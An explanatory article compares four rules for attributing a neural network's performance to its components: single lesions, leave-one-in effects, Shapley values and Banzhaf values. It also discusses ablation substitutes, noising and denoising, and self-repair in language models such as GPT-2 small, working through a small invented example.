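# Which attribution rule fits which question about a neural network: single lesions, leave-one-in effects, Shapley values and Banzhaf values

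## How network components are scored by switching them off

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many small parts arranged in layers. Training adjusts the connections between those parts until the output is good. Nobody assigns the parts their functions, so a finished network comes without a description of what each one does. Neurologists face the same problem with brains and have long learned from injuries by noting which region is damaged and what the patient can no longer do. With a network, researchers can choose which part to switch off, then run the test again and compare the results.

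Comparisons of this kind give each part a score. People use the scores to shrink a network by deleting low-scoring parts, to look for the source of a bad behavior among high-scoring ones, or to try to predict what will happen if several parts fail together.

Researchers use four rules to score the parts of a network. The single-lesion effect is how much performance the intact network loses when one part is switched off. The leave-one-in effect is how well one part performs with all the others switched off. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value come from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how much each member adds to a team. Both average a part's effect over many versions of the network in which some of the other parts are switched off. The four rules can produce four different rankings of the same network's parts, even when each is applied correctly.

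### Components and knockouts

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can switch off separately. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives examples that range from a single neuron to a whole layer. An attention head is between these in size. It moves information from one position in a text to another, and is a standard part of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Researchers choose the size of component to suit their purpose. *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks* (Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues, 2023) scores individual neurons. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Adamczewski, Li and van Gool, 2024) scores whole channels of image networks (a channel is the output of one filter), because deleting a whole channel makes the network faster in practice.

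Switching a component off is called knockout, ablation or lesioning. The simplest way to do it is with a gate. For example, *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) multiplies each attention head's output by 1 to keep the head on or by 0 to switch it off.

Setting a component's output to zero replaces the output rather than removing it, because the later layers still receive a number. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so a knockout has to write something in its place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral setting. For example, if a neuron's output hovers around 5 and never drops below 4, a zero is an extreme signal that the rest of the network never received in training.

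Researchers have therefore tried other substitutes for a component's output. A mean knockout replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs. A resample knockout uses the component's output on a different input. In the counterfactual version, the researcher chooses that input carefully, for instance the same sentence with the names changed. Li and Janson propose using the constant that does the least damage, which they find by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train networks.

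The value substituted for a component's output determines what the knockout removes. Mean and resample knockouts delete only the information that varies from input to input and leave in place whatever is constant, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). If a head pushes the output toward a noun by the same amount on every prompt in a test, a mean knockout keeps that push and a zero knockout removes it. A mean knockout therefore suits a study of how the network picks between two names, while a zero knockout is better for deciding whether to delete the head permanently, since deletion would remove the constant push too.

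The value substituted for a component's output can also do damage of its own, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing happens when the inserted value carries false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or enter a state that no training input produced. Li and Janson measured the damage in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, on a much-studied task called Indirect Object Identification. In this task, two people go to a store, one of them gives something away, and the network has to name the other. For the median component, substituting the least harmful constant did 11.1% as much damage as a zero knockout, 33.0% as much as a mean knockout, and 17.7% as much as resampling. They chose the constant to minimize damage, so it was bound to do less than the other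 methods, but the gap could have been much smaller. For a typical component on this task, most of the damage measured by a zero knockout came from inserting the zero rather than from losing the component's information.

Whether the choice of replacement value changes a conclusion depends on how many components are switched off at once. Oskin located the components that carry a given prediction in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, then ran two tests. Replacing only those components changed the prediction at similar rates, in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. When those components were kept and everything else was replaced, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, but only 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Oskin's explanation is that most of what the components write at a given position pushes away from the predicted word. Zeroing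 nearly everything removes that opposition too, so the predicted word can end up with a higher score than in the intact model.

Oskin tested sets chosen for single predictions, so the percentages will not carry over to other cases, but the pattern matters for the four rules. The more a rule relies on states where most components are off, the more its scores depend on what is substituted for those components. A single-lesion effect involves replacing one component in an otherwise normal network, while a leave-one-in effect involves replacing every component except the one being scored.

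The choice between zero and an average as the replacement value sometimes hardly matters. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged weights (the stored connection strengths) instead of outputs, replacing them with either zeros or the average of the whole weight matrix. Both had almost the same effect on the model's predictions, because that average is tiny compared with the weights it replaced.

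### The score function

Once the researcher has fixed a list of components, a substitute and a test, every set of working components has a score. S is the set of components that work while all the others are knocked out, v(S) is the network's score in that state, and the rule v is the score function. N is the full set and ∅ the empty one, so v(N) is the score of the intact network and v(∅) is its score with every listed component knocked out. Game theorists would call the components players and S a coalition. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses this vocabulary, with the trained network as the game and its performance with the units in S as the coalition's value.

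The researcher chooses what v measures. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues and Adamczewski and colleagues both use accuracy when only the components in S are kept. *Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020) uses the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, so a useful component lowers v instead of raising it. In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which is about scoring input features by the same methods, Covert, Lundberg and Lee describe a wide range of choices, such as a single prediction, the error on that prediction and the average error over a dataset.

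Some of these choices change what a score means in ways that are easy to miss. Li and Janson measure error against the intact network's own predictions instead of the correct answers. A component that causes a mistake then counts as important, because switching it off changes the network's prediction. The same component would get a negative score if error were measured against the correct answers. Two studies can therefore apply the same rule to the same network and get different results because their score functions differ.

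A network with n components has 2ⁿ possible sets S. Four components give 16 sets, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small give about 2 × 10⁴³, too many to list the value of v for each one. A scoring rule replaces that list with n numbers, one per component.

### Four averages of the same quantity

All four rules start from the marginal contribution. Take a component i and a set S of other components that are working. The marginal contribution of i to S is

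v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

the change in score when i comes on and nothing else changes. A component has one marginal contribution for each set of the others, 2ⁿ⁻¹ in all, and they can differ a great deal. Adamczewski and colleagues work through a layer of three nodes whose accuracy is 10% with all three off and 90% with all three on. They switch the nodes on one at a time in each of the six possible orders. In those six orders, node 1 adds anywhere from 5 to 45 percentage points, and 25 on average.

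Let aᵢ(k) be the average marginal contribution of component i over all sets of exactly k other working components, where k runs from 0 to n − 1. Each rule is a weighted average of aᵢ(0), aᵢ(1), …, aᵢ(n − 1).

| Rule | Score of component i | Weight on aᵢ(k) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-lesion effect | v(N) − v(N∖{i}) | everything on k = n − 1 |
| Leave-one-in effect | v({i}) − v(∅) | everything on k = 0 |
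| Shapley value | (1/n) × the sum of aᵢ(k) over all k | 1/n for every k |
| Banzhaf value | (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × the sum of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all S | the share of all sets that have size k |

Here N∖{i} means all the components except i. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, credit the general form to a 1981 theorem by Dubey, Neyman and Weber. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, developed the wider class of "probabilistic" values. Covert and colleagues place all four rules in that class and observe that removing one item, or including one item, puts all the weight on a single marginal contribution.

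Shapley and Banzhaf values both average a component's effect over every set of the other components, but they weight those sets differently. According to *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025), the Shapley value gives equal weight to each set size, while the Banzhaf value gives equal weight to each set. Far more sets are of middling size than of extreme size, so the two weightings diverge as the number of components grows. For one attention head among the 144 in GPT-2 small, about 95% of the Banzhaf weight falls on states in which between 60 and 83 of the other heads are working. Those states receive only a sixth of the Shapley weight, and the rest falls on states with fewer or more working heads.

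Each rule also corresponds to a way of choosing at random which of the other components are working. For the Shapley value, every number of working components is equally likely, and so is every set of a given size. Switching the components on in a random order gives the same distribution. For the Banzhaf value, each of the other components works with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. Changing that probability, called the retention rate, gives a family of further scores. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described his value as a player's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random", a description that fits the Banzhaf value equally well. The argument for preferring Shapley's distribution rests on axioms, chiefly the requirement that the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).

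An average over many states can mislead about a particular state, because a component's marginal contribution can change sign between states. Nagarajan and colleagues found examples of this when treating image patches as components. In a photograph of a stove, the flames supported the answer "stove" when little else was visible, but lowered its score from 9.00 to 7.80 when added to a set of patches that already supported that answer. The Shapley value of the flames was still positive, at 3.60. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that putting all the weight on nearly complete images would capture the negative effect but miss the positive one. Putting it all on nearly empty images would do the reverse.

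### A network with four components

A small invented network with components A, B, C and D shows the disagreement exactly. Its score is 6 if C and at least one of A and B work, plus 1 if D works. C could be a part that reads a signal from either A or B, while D does a small, separate job. All 16 values of v fit in a short table.

| Working among A, B and C | v with D off | v with D on |
|---|---|---|
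| none | 0 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| C only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 6 | 7 |
| B and C | 6 | 7 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 7 |

A makes a difference only when C is working and B is not, because without C nothing reads the signal, and with B the signal is already there. Of the eight sets that B, C and D can form, only {C} and {C, D} meet that condition. A adds 6 to each of these and nothing to the rest, so its Banzhaf value is (6 + 6)/8 = 1.5.

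A's Shapley value is found by grouping the sets of other working components by size, averaging what A adds within each group, and then averaging the four results. With no others working, A adds 0. With one other working, A adds 0 to {B}, 6 to {C} and 0 to {D}, an average of 2. With two working, A adds 0 to {B, C}, 0 to {B, D} and 6 to {C, D}, again an average of 2. With all three working, A adds 0. The Shapley value is (0 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1. The leave-one-in effect is the first of the four averages and the single-lesion effect is the last, so both are 0.

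C adds 6 when A or B is present and 0 otherwise. It therefore adds 0 alone and an average of 4 with one other component (6 with A, 6 with B and 0 with D). Any two or three of the other components include A or B, so the average is 6 for both sizes. The Shapley value is the average across the four sizes, (0 + 4 + 6 + 6)/4 = 4. The Banzhaf value is the average across all eight sets of the other components. C adds 6 to six of them, so the value is 36/8 = 4.5. B has the same scores as A by symmetry, and D adds 1 in every state.

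| Component | Single-lesion | Leave-one-in | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Single lesions and leave-one-in effects both give A a score of zero, because B compensates when A is removed from the intact network, and A has no effect on its own without C. C scores 6 under single lesions and zero under leave-one-in. The rules agree only on D, the one component whose contribution never depends on the others. Depending on the rule, D matters more than A, less than A, or equally. The Shapley values add up to 7, the score of the full network, as they must. The single-lesion scores also add up to 7, but only by coincidence.

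Redundancy like that between A and B also occurs in real networks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in GPT-2 small, on the same task of naming the other person at the store. Three attention heads help write the right name to the output. The score is the margin by which the network prefers the right name to the wrong one, which is 2.57 in the intact model. Knocking out all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. These eight are backup components, which matter little until something else fails, and the takeover is an example of self-repair. Knocking out the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The mismatch is starker in the invented network, where knocking out either A or B alone has no effect but knocking out both lowers the score by 6.

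No attribution rule can fit all the information in a table of 16 values into four scores. Suppose that in a second network A, B, C and D add 1, 1, 4 and 1 to the score, each regardless of the others. Its Shapley values are identical to those of the first network. Yet knocking out A lowers the score by 1 in the second network and by 0 in the first, and knocking out A and B together lowers it by 2 in the second and by 6 in the first. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves the general point for scores of training examples, where the mathematics is the same. With v(∅) set to zero, the functions v that share any given list of Shapley values differ along 2ⁿ − n − 1 independent directions, or 11 for four components. The paper adds that the score functions that arise in machine learning are not arbitrary, and some have enough structure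 for Shapley values to be a good guide.

### Three requests

If every rule discards most of the information in v, it matters which information the user needs. That differs among the three practical uses of component scores.

Pruning means permanently deleting components to make the network smaller or faster. The user chooses a number m of components to keep and wants the set S of that size with the highest v(S). For this purpose, it doesn't matter which component deserves credit for the result or how a network that nobody intends to run would score.

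Removing an unwanted behavior requires a different search. Here v measures how strongly the network shows the behavior, and the user wants a small set R of components such that v(N∖R) is low. Usually a second score function, covering everything the network should keep doing, must also stay high after the removal. When the goal is to repair a fault, v measures correct performance, v(N) is too low, and the user wants a small set of components where a change would raise it. If the change overwrites faulty outputs with outputs from a run that went well, "off" has to mean the faulty value and "on" the healthy one, and the user looks for a small S with a high v(S). Covert and colleagues list explanation methods for input features that carry out such searches directly. Some look for a small set whose removal lowers the score, and others for a small set that keeps the score high on its own. These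 methods select a set and need not score each member by averaging its marginal contributions.

To predict a joint knockout, the user chooses a set R of components and estimates v(N) − v(N∖R) without running the experiment. A ranking of components is not enough, because the estimate must have the right magnitude for any R the user might choose.

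## Testing one component at a time, by removal or by restoration

Each of these requests concerns a set of components, but researchers usually start by testing components one at a time because this takes few runs. Lesioning each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads separately takes 145 runs of the test, including one for the intact network. Testing every pair of heads would take another 10,296.

### Removing one component

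Besides taking little compute, the single-lesion effect measures exactly how much worse the network will get if one particular component fails now and everything else keeps working. No average over other states can improve on it for that purpose. In the invented network with components A to D, A has positive Shapley and Banzhaf values, but its single-lesion effect is 0, which correctly predicts that switching off only A will not reduce performance.

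That forecast includes everything that happens downstream. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) identifies it with what causal inference calls the total effect, which is the change in output after one variable is changed and the consequences spread through the system. The total effect therefore includes any failure of later components that depended on the missing one, as well as any compensation by later components.

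A large single-lesion effect is evidence that the network needs the component, as it needs C. A small effect is much weaker evidence that a component is useless, because removing one of two redundant components, such as A or B, has little effect while the other remains.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for groups of this kind. It looks for attention heads whose removal makes a model talk like a patient with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage, when the model retells Cinderella or explains how to make a peanut butter sandwich. The search first removes each head alone and ranks the heads by the probability of aphasia that a trained classifier assigns to the result. It then removes heads cumulatively in that order until the probability passes 50%, and finally restores any head whose removal isn't needed for the effect. The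 search reached its target in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. When it ended with more than one head, no single removal could have passed 50%, because the search would have stopped after the first head. The single-lesion ranking may still have helped, since a rival method that sampled whole sets of heads, guided by the same classifier, succeeded in only 23 of the 42 combinations.

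### Keeping one component

The leave-one-in effect measures what a component can do without the others. It also takes one run per component, and redundancy doesn't mask the component's effect, because its backups are off. Suppose the researcher lists only A and B as components and leaves C running throughout. A and B then each earn 6 points alone, although single lesions give both 0. For someone who wants to know which parts can perform a function by themselves, 6 is the right value for each.

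The result also depends heavily on which components are on the list. In the example, adding C to the list drops the scores of A and B to 0, because nothing is left to use their signal. Most components of a deep network work on the output of earlier ones and feed later ones, so fewer of them can have an effect alone as the list grows. Each score also comes from a state in which nearly every component carries a substitute value, and Oskin found that the choice of substitute matters most in that state.

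### Noising and denoising

Researchers studying language models use two related tests that leave the rest of the network running. Both need a clean input and a corrupted input. The clean input is one the network handles correctly, such as the sentence about two people at a store. The corrupted input is a variant that calls for a different answer, such as the same sentence with other names.

In noising, the researcher runs the network on the clean input and replaces one component's output with its value from the corrupted run. This is a single lesion with a counterfactual substitute. In denoising, the researcher runs the network on the corrupted input, replaces one component's output with its value from the clean run, and measures how much of the correct behavior returns.

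Denoising resembles leave-one-in because only one component is in its healthy state, but it differs in two ways. During denoising, the other components still run, though on the wrong input, and those in later layers respond to the restored value. The restored value also comes from a run in which every earlier component was healthy, so it reflects their contributions, whereas a component in a leave-one-in test computes its output from what the knocked-out components before it supply.

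In the invented network, suppose A and B feed C, and a corrupted input removes the signal from A and B and whatever D responds to, so the score falls to 0. Restoring A's clean output brings back 6 points, because C is still running and receives it. Restoring C's clean output also brings back 6, because that output already contains what C received from A and B.

| Component | Noising (single lesion) | Leave-one-in | Denoising |
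|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The denoising scores add up to 19, even though the network's best score is 7, because A, B and C can each restore the same 6 points and the sum counts those points three times.

### AND, OR and ADDER structures

A and B each score 0 under noising and 6 under denoising because C needs only one of them. If C needed both, corrupting either one would remove 6 points, and restoring either one alone would add none.

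Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They study circuits, the subsets of a network's components and connections that carry out a given task, and sort the connections by how the receiving component combines its inputs. In an AND structure, the receiver works only if all its senders do. In an OR structure, one working sender is enough. In an ADDER structure, the senders' contributions add up.

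They build each structure in a toy transformer with one layer and two heads. Each head outputs a constant, and a small function m is applied to the sum x of the two outputs. When both heads output 1, m(x) = max(0, x − 1) gives an AND and m(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) gives an OR. For the ADDER, the heads output 1 and 1.5, and m returns the sum unchanged. Neither head feeds the other, so denoising and leave-one-in coincide here.

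| Structure | Output with both heads on | Loss when one head goes off | Gain when one head comes on alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Noising and denoising both find every sender in an ADDER. Noising also finds every sender in an AND but can miss those in an OR, while denoising does the reverse.

How much a noising study misses depends on the search. A method that scores each connection while all the others stay intact misses both connections in an OR, since either one can sustain the output alone. A greedy search finds one of them, because it leaves a connection corrupted whenever corrupting it made no difference. Corrupting the first connection has no effect, so it stays corrupted. Corrupting the second then makes the output collapse, so the search keeps that connection in the circuit. The order of testing determines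 which one it keeps.

Chen and colleagues looked for this arbitrariness in GPT-2 small by extracting circuits with 30 random seeds and counting the connections that differed from one seed's circuit to another's. On the task about the two people at the store, with circuits of 1,000 connections, a greedy search using noising alone produced circuits that differed between seeds by about 22 more connections than those found by combining noising and denoising. For a method that learns which connections to keep, the gap was about 90. Deleting a circuit found by the combined method also damaged the network more than deleting one found by noising alone, which is expected if the combined method's circuit includes the stand-ins.

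When Chen and colleagues compared their structures with the known roles of heads in that task, the ORs almost always joined heads with the same role, and the ANDs joined heads with different ones. This fits the idea that ORs are backups and ANDs are steps that need each other. The sorting is rough. A connection counts as part of an OR if the denoising circuit includes it and the noising circuit does not, so the labels depend on giving the two circuits the same number of connections. If the noising circuit is much larger, ADDER connections are mislabeled as ANDs. Chen and colleagues also concede that their contribution is mostly theoretical. A combined circuit run on its own reproduces the network's behavior about as well as an ordinary one, because half of an OR is enough to do so.

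### How far the two measures disagree

Real components rarely behave like clean logic gates, so it helps to measure how much removal and restoration disagree. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives such a measure. A transformer's components add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. Information from the rest of the network also reaches those layers without passing through the component being tested. The component and everything that bypasses it can each be clean or corrupted, which gives four possible runs. Y(bypass, component) denotes the network's score in each run.

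- The noising effect is Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted).
- The denoising effect is Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted). In causal inference this is the pure indirect effect, the part that flows through the component alone.
- The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect.

The noising effect equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. The interaction is positive when the component has a larger effect with the rest of the network intact, as in an AND, and negative when it has a smaller effect, as in an OR. For A in the invented network, the pure indirect effect is 6 and the interaction is −6, so the noising effect is 0.

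The interaction between the component and the bypass is δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is the average curvature of the later layers' effect on the score (formally, the averaged matrix of second derivatives). The interaction is zero if the component's output or the bypass is the same for both inputs, or if the later layers simply add the two effects together. Otherwise, removal and restoration can disagree more when the inputs differ more.

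The measurements follow that pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models by each measure, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical.

| Task | How the corrupted input differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
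| Indirect-object identification | the two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | one pronoun changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a later year | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect-object identification | new names, none of them repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect-object identification | new names, none of them repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
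| Completing a later year | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

When the input changes minimally, the choice between removal and restoration hardly matters. With a bigger change, the two tests' rankings are barely related in the larger GPT-2 models. Tests on artificially constructed networks would not have revealed this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also checked 129 small transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs as benchmarks, and the interaction was practically zero everywhere in 99 of them.

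Tests can agree closely and still miss important heads. Swapping the two names leaves one of them repeated in the sentence, so the output of the heads that detect the repetition barely changes. Noising then leaves all four induction heads, which help with that detection, out of the top 26. When the swap is replaced by new names with no repetition, one of those four ranks as the second most important head in the model.

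The individual heads show what each measure misses. Wang and colleagues had assigned 26 heads of GPT-2 small a role in this task. Name movers copy the right name to the output. S-Inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, which belongs to the subject (S), the person who gives something away. Several kinds of heads in earlier layers detect the repetition. Negative name movers push against the right answer. In the table, L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, effects are changes in the margin between the right and wrong name, and ranks are out of 144.

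| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) |
| L4H11 | previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) |

When the rest of the network runs on the corrupted sentence (denoising), L9H9 contributes more to the right answer than any other head. In a clean run, most of that contribution is redundant, and the head's effect is only 0.294 (2.575 − 2.281). L9H6 is the second most helpful head by denoising, but corrupting it in a clean run (noising) makes the network slightly better at the task. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th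 by noising.

Denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repetition. Noising places all nine of them in the top 26, while denoising places only L5H5 there. Restoring one detector has little effect in a run where all other activations indicate that no name occurs twice. For a similar reason, L8H6, the most important head by noising, ranks 133rd by denoising.

These figures are averages over 1,000 pairs of sentences. For 22 of the 26 heads, the denoising effect varies from sentence to sentence by more than the size of its average. The single-head scores also don't determine the effect of removing several heads at once, for which Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a separate theorem.

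### Self-repair

The main objection to single lesions is self-repair. If the rest of the network makes up for a missing component, the measured loss understates what the component was doing.

McGrath and colleagues found this problem in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, one can calculate how much a layer adds directly to the logit of the predicted word (the raw score from which the model computes the word's probability), with everything else held fixed. Knocking out the layer should lower the logit by at least that much, since it may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. On 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, the knockout usually lowered the logit by less. After a middle layer was knocked out, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect,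 after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more after the knockout. In others, late MLP layers (the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention) had been pushing down the predicted word and now pushed it down less. A toy model shows why we can't distinguish these cases with a single lesion. Let a component x copy an input u, and let the output be y = x + f, where f is the rest of the network. If f always equals −x, the output is 0 with or without x. If f is 0 while x works and u when x is missing, the output is u with or without x. The single-lesion effect of x is 0 in both networks, even though x never had any net influence in the first and produced the whole output in the second until f replaced it.

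In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the gap between the change in the correct word's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, the repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some repair, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the repair was larger than the head's direct effect, and the model did better without the head.

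Part of the recovery came from LayerNorm rather than from other components taking over. Before a transformer computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger, including other components' support for the right word. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. The amplification also depends on the substitute value. For one head they examined closely, on the words where it contributed most, the amplification occurred in every case with zeros but in about 91% of cases with resampled values.

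Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to small groups of neurons whose outputs oppose a head's output and weaken when the head is removed. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt, and the researchers concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

They also offered the best defense of single lesions, which is that importance is very unevenly spread across components. If a few heads matter a hundred times more than the rest, they stay at the top even when self-repair hides a large fraction of their effect. This defense works for finding the major parts of a circuit, but not for borderline components or where repair is complete. A major head can end up near the bottom of the list, as L9H6 did.

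### Repair or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (October 2026) argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have one main explanation, and that "repair" is the wrong word for it. In their view, some later components constantly counteract an earlier one in proportion to its signal. Knocking out the earlier component removes both its signal and the opposition to it, which looks like repair although nothing has switched on.

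A knockout cannot test this idea, because it yields a single point, and a component that wakes up in an emergency could produce the same point as one that had been pushing back all along. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the size of the intervention. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. The model sees one statement at a time and has to answer whether it is true or false. Take a neuron whose output is a on the statement in question and a′ on its partner. With the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2, replacing the output with a value v amounts to a dose of

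λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's output unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the neuron's value on the partner statement. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint of the two values, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. Suppose the neuron outputs 10 on a true statement and 8 on its false partner. Setting the output to 9 gives a dose of 0. Deleting the neuron by setting its output to zero gives a dose of −9, which pushes it nine times as far past the midpoint as the false statement would. Replacing the output with a mean or a resampled value also gives a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it, and it varies from one pair of statements to the next.

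Under the proposed law, a later component's contribution to the verdict equals a constant plus γλ, where λ is the strength of the signal. A relay, which passes the signal on, has a positive γ. A counterweight has a negative γ, so its contribution rises as the signal fades. The contribution of a backup that activates only when the signal gets too weak would instead stay flat until that point and then change.

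Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Of 81 later units that those neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably to the dose, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at +½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses the team checked.

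The evidence supports a gradual response more strongly than a straight line. The extra doses lie between the fitted ones, and a gentle curve through the same three points predicts the responses to them more accurately. The responses level off past −1. The units come from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues picked them because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ for other tasks or units.

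The researchers next tested GPT-2 small on the task with the two names, where the self-repair debate began. They varied the dose on two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, and measured the responses of the ten heads of the published circuit in later layers. Seven heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Two barely responded. The last head's response was curved, but it straightened when the researchers also held the negative name mover L10H7 fixed. L10H7 was the strongest counterweight, with a slope about seven times the next largest.

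Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the "backup" heads another way, by knocking out all three name movers and measuring the backups again. L10H2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. This is compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' measurements, in which the same two heads have the steepest slopes among the backups. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers contribute about the same whether or not the name movers work, so calling them backups is misleading. Finding the heads that do compensate requires a second round of knockouts with the first set already off, as in Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation.

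"Standing opposition" requires only a negative slope, so a counterweight may support the right answer in the intact network and support it more after the damage. The name mover L10H0, for example, is one of the seven counterweights. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separate the two cases on the same task. They split the repair that follows the loss of several heads into the release of known suppressor heads, the net response of all other components, and the change in normalization. With ten heads knocked out in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits. Released suppression supplied 0.32, the other components 0.51, and normalization the rest. The suppressor heads had contributed only 0.41 logits of suppression before the knockout, so releasing all of it could not have accounted for the full repair.

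This counts against the simpler explanation that self-repair consists only of suppressors suppressing less, but it doesn't refute Ahmad and colleagues. The 0.51 includes every MLP layer, where there may be more opposition that nobody has labeled, and a component that gradually increases its support also fits their law.

If the rest of the network responds in proportion to the disturbance, a component's score in a single-lesion test depends partly on how far the substitute value lies from the normal one. The same method of removal may disturb two heads by very different amounts. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the two name movers' outputs with averages, L9H9 stayed within the range between its two natural values, or no further outside it than the partner's value, on 92% of sentence pairs, while L9H6 did so on only 60%.

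The amount of repair also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six models of the Pythia family, which share their training data, after removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits to the right name. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, fully compensated and ended about 0.05 logits above its intact score. The largest, with 12 billion, lost 0.38 of the 0.5 logits. It had much less suppression to release (0.2 logits against 1.1), and its other heads responded less. On this task, the drop in score after a knockout was therefore much closer to the removed heads' contribution in the larger model.

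## The Shapley value as one fair score for every purpose

Single lesions and denoising each test a component while the rest of the network is in one fixed state, and self-repair shows how much the result can depend on that state. Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain lesions, and some stopped relying on any single state. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) proposed knocking out many different combinations of parts and scoring each part by its Shapley value. They named the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis and described it as "axiomatic, scalable, and rigorous". They said it accurately measures each part's contribution and overcomes several shortcomings of earlier methods for locating functions.

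### The case for a single score

The Sprague effect, first described in cats in 1966, shows how single lesions can mislead. Damaging the visual cortex impairs an animal's sight, but also damaging another part of the brain, the superior colliculus, partly restores it. Someone who had seen only the first lesion would conclude that sight depends on the damaged piece of cortex.

Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) describes ten small transformers trained to sort. Knocking out certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while knocking them out together lowered it by 43.8. In one of the ten, the single knockouts raised accuracy slightly, but the joint knockout reduced it from 73% to zero.

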